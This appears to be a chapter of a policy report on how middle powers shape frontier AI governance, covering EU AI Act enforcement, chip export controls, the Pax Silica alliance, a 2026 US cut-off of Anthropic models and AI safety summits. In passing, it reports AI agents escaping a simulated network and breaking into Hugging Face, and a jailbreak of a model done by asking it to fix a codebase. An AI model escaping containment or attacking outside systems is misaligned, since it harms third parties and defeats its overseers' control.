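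The law has therefore changed what companies have to disclose. A House of Commons committee could only ask Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic refused, whereas a developer that refuses a formal request from the Commission risks a fine. The Act may also have affected incident reporting. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

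It is less clear whether the Act covers what went wrong. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption excludes testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a simulated network and attacks a real company doesn't fit neatly into either category. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act.

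If the lawyers are right, the Act gives the EU little authority over a model that a company uses internally but does not yet sell in Europe. AISI's testing before release has the same weakness.

The AI Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. AISI, which has no law to enforce, had far more. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the unit to have 100. In November 2026, campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders for more capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

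Recalling a popular model would also hurt the Europeans who use it, so a fine or a short restriction is a more credible threat.

### Rules in the other middle powers

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar duties in nineteen countries and the EU. They chose the sample for regional spread, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and Switzerland, and partly for the languages the team could read. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

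They coded laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, noting who had to do what and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries without a rule from those nobody had checked. They used AI models to help extract much of the data, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions applied to what people do with AI nearly four times as often as to what a system can do, so a regulator would usually have to wait for someone to misuse a model before acting. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

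The 22% figure is based on a count of provisions and does not measure their effects, so a country with one strict law and twenty guidance documents would look weaker than a country with one mild law and no guidance. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished agreements with developers. The lack of evaluation duties is a more reliable finding because it does not depend on how many documents each country issued.

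South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but has weak penalties. It requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative whom the government can hold responsible. Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A frontier developer would spend more than the maximum fine on the paperwork, so it has more reason to comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government than to avoid the fine.

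In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would require developers of systemic-risk models to document their tests, and any risks they could not remove, before a commercial release. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies and has not yet become law. If it does, it will probably change little, because developers could comply cheaply by reusing much of the work they have done for the EU.

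### Does Europe change the model or only the paperwork?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act will have a Brussels effect, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from data protection. To comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed their data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation.

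Iradukunda (2025) replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it, and that signatories will treat the Code as a worldwide minimum because a separate model for each market would be expensive. Christoph comes close to this view by making an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough.

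European law probably affects some safety choices outside Europe more than others. Security is the hardest to confine to Europe, because the model Europeans use can also be stolen from an American server. Test results also apply wherever a company sells the same model. Filters on dangerous requests are easier to vary by country, and a company can send an incident report to Brussels without telling anyone else. Delay is the easiest to confine, because a company can release the model later in Europe than elsewhere. European law is therefore much more likely to improve testing and security worldwide than to slow development.

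Developers' published safety frameworks are a partial test of whether European rules changed company behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI both published one in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before the EU finished the Code. The companies could foresee European rules, but they also had their own reasons to publish, and many developers promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul.

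The Code's drafters borrowed from existing company practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft of the safety chapter with companies' own documents and finds a relevant passage from at least five companies for most of the measures. CSET, however, judges that the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

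Both can be right, because each measure may have a precedent at several companies even if no single company follows all the measures. A company's policy on a similar subject may also commit it to much less than the Code would. For example, the Code calls for companies to appoint someone to check their risk management for the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) pairs this with an Anthropic rule that requires audits of its security programme, with the results reported to management. Anthropic's rule is older than the Code, but it covers only security.

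AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* identifies more substantial additions. The Code asks companies to estimate the actual risk, whereas they had typically compared test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also makes them commit to risk tiers in advance and publish summaries of their reports on each model.

xAI provides the most suggestive timing. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version that spring, and released one in August, weeks after signing the safety chapter. California had not yet passed its law. But xAI had promised a framework at Seoul, so the Code may only have hurried it along. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had published its own framework in February 2025. A company could evidently have a framework without accepting the EU's terms for one.

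### Separating Brussels from Sacramento

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes the EU's influence harder to identify because it imposes some of the same requirements and took effect in January 2026, after the EU's duties began but before their enforcement.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office, with a published summary | Published, with redactions allowed |
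| Outside evaluators | Expected, with two exceptions | The company must disclose how far it used them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | Fifteen days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to stop sales | Yes | No |

A framework that a company first published in 2026 is weak evidence of EU law's effect, because California's SB 53 would have required it anyway. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and presented it as a response to that law.

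Evidence of a European effect has to come from practices that only the EU asks for. If companies began hiring outside evaluators for every major model, or publishing forecasts of when they would reach the next risk tier, the Code would be a likely cause. But the practice would also have to be new, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving models to AISI and its American counterpart in 2024.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the Code adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. European law adds powers to demand access to a model, take it off the market and impose much larger fines. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but if a court or Congress overrode SB 53, American developers would still owe the EU a framework and incident reports. So far, however, the EU has not used most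 of these extra powers, and nearly all the visible changes in companies' frameworks could have happened without them.

### American pressure and what the EU gave up

The American government has repeatedly threatened countries that regulate its technology companies. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum proposing tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that he considered unfair. That April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against any country with discriminatory digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

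Some governments gave way quickly. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a joint statement that November, South Korea promised that its rules for digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Alliance theory would predict this concession, since South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, but the promise was vague enough to leave the AI Basic Act in place.

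The EU made a smaller concession. In its August 2025 trade statement with the United States, it promised not to charge internet companies fees for using European networks and said it would address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement did not mention the AI Act.

The AI Omnibus looks like a larger concession, though many Europeans wanted it too. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, after months of American complaints. In July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. American pressure may have helped one side of a European argument, much as allies sometimes help one side of an argument in Washington. The Omnibus also added a ban on sexual deepfakes that American developers have to obey.

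The rules that matter most for frontier AI survived almost intact. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 despite the American letter, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on the date set in the original Act. Most of the American threats concerned taxes, online speech and competition, where European rules had already cost American companies billions. The leading American developers had mostly signed the Code, so their government had less reason to oppose it. The public might never find out about private concessions, such as a decision by the AI Office not to open a case because it feared tariffs.

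### Whether attention weakens such laws

Leicht argues that the EU will struggle to repeat its earlier successes because using a consumer market to influence foreign companies works best when few politicians are watching. Officials can then agree on technical rules, and companies build their operations around them before opposition forms. He thinks the GDPR may have succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for this approach, and he expects any developer that finds a European rule too burdensome to ask the American administration for help.

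The GDPR is an awkward example for Leicht's argument about attention. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to it after intense lobbying by American companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made privacy front-page news, and in March 2014 the Parliament approved its version by 621 votes to 10. Public attention in Europe seems to have helped the law. Leicht's argument works better if it is about attention in the White House, which had not yet begun to treat European technology rules as a reason for tariffs.

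Attention has had mixed effects on AI as well. Trump dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and his administration opposes international rules. But the breaches of summer 2026 gave the Commission a reason to use its new powers against the two best-known developers within weeks. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres (Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*).

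None of this refutes Leicht's prediction, which concerns rules that become "actually burdensome". Answering questions takes some lawyers' time and may embarrass a frontier developer. An order to keep a new model off the European market until the developer had fixed a flaw would burden it far more, and would give it a much stronger reason to ask Washington for help.

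## Control of chips and of access to models

Besides using tariffs, the United States could help that developer by cutting other countries off from American models and the chips that run them. But American developers depend on foreign suppliers too. No country can make the most advanced AI chips alone, and several of the hardest steps take place in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

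### Four suppliers and what they depend on

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, though Nikon and Canon in Japan make some. ASML took about twenty years to turn EUV from a research project into a machine for mass production, so a rival would probably need many years too. China has tried harder than anyone to do without ASML, but its own lithography production still meets only about 1% of its needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. ASML relies on the United States because it makes key parts of its EUV light source in San Diego.

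Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the market for the machines that apply it. But a large market share does not always give a country much leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers used their stocks, found other suppliers and kept their factories running. Japan still approved many shipments, so this was a mild test of its leverage, but the restrictions gave South Korea a reason to develop alternatives. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, which may limit its leverage over Washington.

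Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, so replacing even a small part of its Taiwanese output took more than four years. TSMC needs American machines and software, and Taiwan needs American weapons. In 2020 the United States barred the use of American technology to make chips for China's Huawei, and TSMC gave up one of its largest customers as a result.

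The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung sold about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips in 2025. Most of the rest came from Micron, which is American, so this is in principle the easiest of the four supplies to replace, although a memory shortage makes that hard at present. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that the industry expects shortages to last well into the 2030s. The United States also has leverage over South Korea, because it stations troops there and because both companies need its permission to bring advanced equipment into their factories in China.

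The foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or parts, gives the United States legal power over suppliers that rely on its technology. A supplier that defied the United States could lose the software or components it needs to keep producing. Withholding supplies would also take a while to hurt an AI developer, whereas the developer can switch off a model in an afternoon. If ASML stopped delivering machines to TSMC, the ones already installed would go on making chips.

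### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the American controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It had consulted its allies but acted alone, which CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls "a major diplomatic gamble". Japan and the Netherlands were also key producers of this equipment, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes. If their companies had kept selling it to China, the controls would have hurt China much less, and American equipment makers would have lost customers to foreign rivals.

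The Netherlands and Japan therefore had something the United States needed, and they were reluctant to give it up. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said her country would make its own assessment and not copy the American rules, according to The Diplomat (2023). ASMI, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, expected the American restrictions to affect 40% of its sales in China, or about 6% of its total sales, since China provided 16% of its revenue. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* reports that both governments also feared competitors would take over the Chinese market and use the income to catch up.

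The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal in Washington in late January 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes a White House spokesman who said the talks also covered aid to Ukraine and other issues. The Dutch, who had already barred exports of EUV machines to China, agreed to limit some DUV machines too. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September, nine and eleven months after the American controls.

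ASML benefited from the delay. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, although many of those machines were older orders that ASML had been too busy to fill. The two governments also kept servicing out of the deal. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain equipment in Chinese factories even if they can no longer sell it there, while American toolmakers cannot.

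In September 2024 the Netherlands gained some autonomy by tightening its own export controls. The United States had been restricting exports of certain ASML machines that the Dutch did not restrict, so ASML had to ask American officials for permission to export them. Once the Dutch rules matched, ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead (Van Ouwerkerk 2024, *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*). That December the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls.

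American pressure clearly changed Dutch and Japanese policy. The two allies influenced the timing of the controls, the list of machines and the rules on servicing, but they did not change the American aim. Their own security concerns about China may partly explain their cooperation, although the Dutch had seen no need to restrict these DUV machines before the Americans asked.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gaps. It would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If they did not, the United States would impose its own by widening the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing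 machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

A chipmaker that can't buy new machines falls much further behind if it also loses servicing. For example, a chipmaker with 100 machines might plan to buy 20 more over the next year. If it can't buy any, it ends the year with 100, 17% fewer than planned. If it also loses servicing, and 3% of its working machines break down each month, it ends the year with about 69, 42% fewer than planned.

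The bill's sponsors have already narrowed it, but Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the new version kept the nationwide ban on ASML's DUV immersion machines. ASML and the Dutch government opposed the bill, but so did others with an interest in trade with China, and CSIS points out that it conflicted with the White House's wish to ease economic tensions with Beijing. Dutch lobbying may have helped one side of a debate within the United States, as Schmidt's did over the zero option.

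Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. He warned that cooperation was at risk of becoming "cooperation by force", according to Euronext. In November his government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

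The Dutch have a lot to lose. China accounted for 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, by CSIS's figures, compared with about 16% for the United States. Quell reports that ASML expects the Chinese share to be around 20% this year, or about €2.3 billion in a quarter like its latest. China can also retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government, partly under American pressure, took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China then retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (June 2026) noted that China was tightening exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

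No supplier is known to have asked for a safety concession, such as longer testing of American AI models, in return for its cooperation. Such a request would have been odd in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few trade ministers had thought about frontier AI. It would be less odd in 2026, but Sjoerdsma's public objections to the MATCH Act are about sales, sovereignty and Dutch national security. The American side has not connected the controls to AI safety either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) justifies them by citing AI's effect on military power. A supplier may have raised safety privately, but a government that had won a concession would probably have wanted public credit for it.

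The Netherlands also has better uses for its leverage, such as protecting ASML. If it gave up some of that protection in exchange for a safety commitment, every country would benefit, but the Netherlands alone would bear ASML's losses. Some writers have proposed withholding chip supplies until developers accept safety rules, but no supplier has tried it.

### Pax Silica

While lobbying against the MATCH Act in Washington that June, Sjoerdsma also signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) said membership would make the country more resilient and help it keep its leading role in chips.

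The United States launched the Pax Silica alliance in December 2025 with a small group that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. India joined in February 2026. The EU signed on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the alliance had 24 members by then. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, has not signed but supports the principles through a separate statement, according to Startmag.

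The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text as published by the Government of Lithuania, requires very little of members. It relies on verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "support". Members agree to cooperate on investment screening, unfair trade and the protection of sensitive technology, but the text sets no deadlines, quotas or penalties. Under the text, members will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but it does not define a trusted partner or specify what happens if a member withholds access.

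In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second document that deals with regulation more directly. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and sets out plans for joint work on energy, minerals, data centres and AI models. It mentions "secure and trusted" AI but does not commit the signatories to testing models for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Months earlier, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the alliance, had said that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulations, according to New India Abroad.

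Pax Silica probably does little for most members' bargaining power, and may weaken it. Members do not promise to negotiate as a group or to refuse private deals, so the United States can bargain with each separately. A larger membership also gives the United States more places to buy minerals or build data centres, so each supplier can demand less, as in the 100-unit example. ASML does not face this competition, because no other member makes EUV machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a unified chip policy leaves Europe in a weaker bargaining position than ASML should give it.

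Membership does give governments regular contact with American officials, and some have used it to make themselves more useful. G42, a state-linked AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has offered a system that continuously tracks where American chips are and who uses them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. This addresses the American worry that chips will reach China. Similar tracking might one day help verify limits on AI training, but the Emirates offered G42's system to get more chips.

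### The June 2026 cut-off

An American order tested Pax Silica's promise of access six months after the founding members made it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was the more heavily safeguarded one for the general public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

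Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that this had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the report of the jailbreak came from Amazon and raised fears in the White House that China could gain access to Mythos 5.

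The legal basis was unusual. Officials had previously held that using software on a remote server was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give them power over it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the government's worry about foreign military intelligence, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

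Close allies lost access along with everyone else. Tools that British hospitals, companies and researchers had built on Fable 5 stopped working. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, following weeks of negotiation. The ban also applied to allied safety institutes, and Britain got no exemption even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

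The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to eventually lift the restriction for the whole world rather than exempt any one country, which is roughly what happened.

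| Date | American decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | No customers, because Anthropic disabled both models |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 exempted for "certain trusted partners" | More than 100 American companies and institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | All controls lifted | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July; Anthropic began arranging wider access to Mythos 5 |

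The partial release on 26 June gave American organisations access first. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes the recipients as American firms, and Mayer Brown notes that the exemption also covered their foreign employees. A French engineer at an American bank could therefore have had access before the French government did.

Full access returned on terms that Anthropic agreed with the US government. The company promised to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. There is no sign that any ally helped set these terms.

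Allied complaints may have added to the pressure on the White House, but several American causes explain the reversal at least as well. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe had asked for an end to the ban. Anthropic was losing business to rivals and had accepted new conditions, and the order faced a lawsuit. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the politics behind the decision as unclear. If allied pressure had been decisive, an ally would probably have regained access before 1 July, or at least when the American firms did.

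No ally is known to have threatened to withhold anything in return. The Netherlands and the EU both signed the Pax Silica declaration while they still had no access to the models. When a reporter asked that week how the ban fitted with the alliance, a State Department representative replied that promoting and protecting American technology were "not mutually exclusive", according to The National.

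### Sovereign AI as an outside option

The cut-off led politicians across Europe to call for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power that their own countries control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the cut-off to the 2008 financial crisis because so much depended on one provider.

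The European Commission published the EU's main programme, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, so it cannot have been a response to the ban. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. About 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its buy-European rules under American pressure.

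The sums are large for Europe but small for the AI industry. The package's target is worth about $490 billion over ten years, while Anthropic alone disclosed $895 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments in November, according to *2 November 2026* (2026), a news digest from seldon.report. Tripling Europe's capacity in five to seven years means growing by 17% to 25% a year. If capacity in the rest of the world grew by 40% a year, it would increase more than tenfold in seven years, and Europe would have less than a third of its present share.

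A country can have a useful outside option without matching American companies. If the United States cuts it off, it needs enough computing power to run a decent model for its hospitals and ministries, which takes far less than training a new one. How well each alternative works depends on what the United States withholds.

| Alternative | If the United States cuts off a model | If the United States stops chip exports |
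|---|---|---|
| An open model already downloaded | Available at once, though weaker than the best | Keeps working on existing chips |
| National data centres with American chips | Can run an open or domestic model | Keep working but cannot easily expand |
| A domestic developer such as Mistral | Can supply and update a replacement | Falls further behind as its chips age |
| Computing shared among several countries | Gives members more capacity in an emergency | Members can share what they have, but all face the same shortage |

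American control of chips is therefore the main weakness of sovereign AI programmes. In November 2026 new American rules targeted Chinese companies that rent computing power through foreign cloud providers. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article. Banks withheld about $500 million of credit for a Singaporean company's plan to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Singapore was affected even though it had belonged to Pax Silica from the start.

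Chinese open models are the cheapest alternative, but a government cannot count on getting later versions, because China introduced its first export controls on frontier AI in the autumn. A government that relied on Chinese models to escape American pressure could become dependent on China instead.

Sharing computing power would give each country more for its money. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the cut-off that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A shared system would be harder for the United States to isolate than five separate ones, but members would first have to agree on who gets priority in an emergency, when they would all want computing power most. Most spending is still national. South Korea, for example, doubled its spending on sovereign computing in the autumn, and Britain had set up a £500 million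 fund for domestic AI developers before the ban.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, questions whether Europe needs to join the race. She told Nolan that it could build smaller, more efficient models, since a gap of a few percentage points may not justify the cost of closing it. Her argument is persuasive for everyday office work but less so for cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses.

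### Whether fear of losing access silences allies on safety

Snyder's theory predicts that an ally worried about abandonment will move closer to its patron. The first reactions to the cut-off fit this fairly well. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, spoke about drones, cyber defence and the country's own AI capability. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry. Less than two weeks after the models went offline, 35 countries signed the joint statement in favour of pro-growth regulation.

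But many of those countries would probably have signed anyway. Gulf states that want data centres had reasons to support light regulation long before June, and a non-binding statement commits them to little. The timing shows that losing access did not make these governments insist on safety terms, but it does not show that fear changed their minds.

The silence did not last. By November both the EU and Britain were pressing developers to disclose more, and the July breaches had given them a strong new reason. The AI Act had also already set the date for enforcement, so EU officials could carry on without first asking ministers to risk a new quarrel with Washington.

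The cut-off also made it awkward for allies to ask for both access and safety. The US government had justified the ban by saying a model's safeguards were too weak. Any ally that wanted the model back therefore had reason to argue that the danger was small or that its users could be trusted. If Britain had asked in June for stronger safeguards, it would have given American officials another reason to keep the model offline.

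## What summits and coalitions have achieved

A government reluctant to raise safety one-on-one with the United States can raise it alongside others. Middle powers have hosted five major meetings on AI since 2023, and the United States, China or both attended each one. The hosts' aims can therefore be compared with what the leading AI states were willing to sign and what governments and companies did afterwards.

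### Bletchley, November 2023

Rishi Sunak wanted governments to agree that frontier AI could be dangerous, and developers to let governments test models before release. He partly achieved both aims at the Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China signed, but the declaration did not require them to do anything.

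The promise on testing was in a separate document, which China did not join. By the following April, most of the companies that had agreed to it had still not given Britain's institute a model to test before release. Much of the promise also came from the United States, where the White House had obtained commitments to outside testing from the leading developers in July 2023. Japan chaired the G7 that year and led it to a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser quoted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), said the code "built heavily upon" the same White House commitments.

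The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit was the International AI Safety Report. The governments there commissioned an international panel, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to summarise the evidence on AI's risks. The panel published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

### What developers promised at Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024 and asked companies for more specific promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. The signatories included the main American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, saying what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

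| Promise | Later conduct |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Twelve of the twenty had done so by March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Zhipu and Mistral had not. |
| Tell the public how the company is applying it | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach. |
| Explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in testing | OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the British and American institutes. The promise did not oblige them to submit every model, and in 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. |
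| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limit | OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not confirm whether the breach had reached the limit in its framework. |

The clearest success is that companies published safety frameworks. The Seoul summit could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit opened. The maximum is ten if Google was working to the summit's timetable. Some of these nine or ten companies would probably have published anyway because of the coming European rules.

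The promise not to develop a dangerous model matters most and is the hardest to check. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" tier of risk, at which the company pledged to halt development until it had better controls. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought the July breach might have reached that tier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The Seoul text called for this kind of restraint, but OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, so the company would have had reasons to pause even if it had signed nothing.

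Each company also sets its own limit and can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU had agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, but China did not sign, and the governments never produced the thresholds.

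### Paris and New Delhi

France, the next host, shifted the focus to investment and the economic benefits of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The British government gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

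Donald Trump's return to office helps to explain why safety lost ground, but Kraus shows that the change began earlier, and the middle powers themselves had partly stopped asking for safety. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed covering such models eighteen months earlier. Between those dates, Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. When Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, the leaders' statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

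India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and wanted poorer countries to have a larger share of AI's benefits and more say in its governance. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. The United States could sign easily because the text was voluntary and mostly about access, skills and growth. During the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

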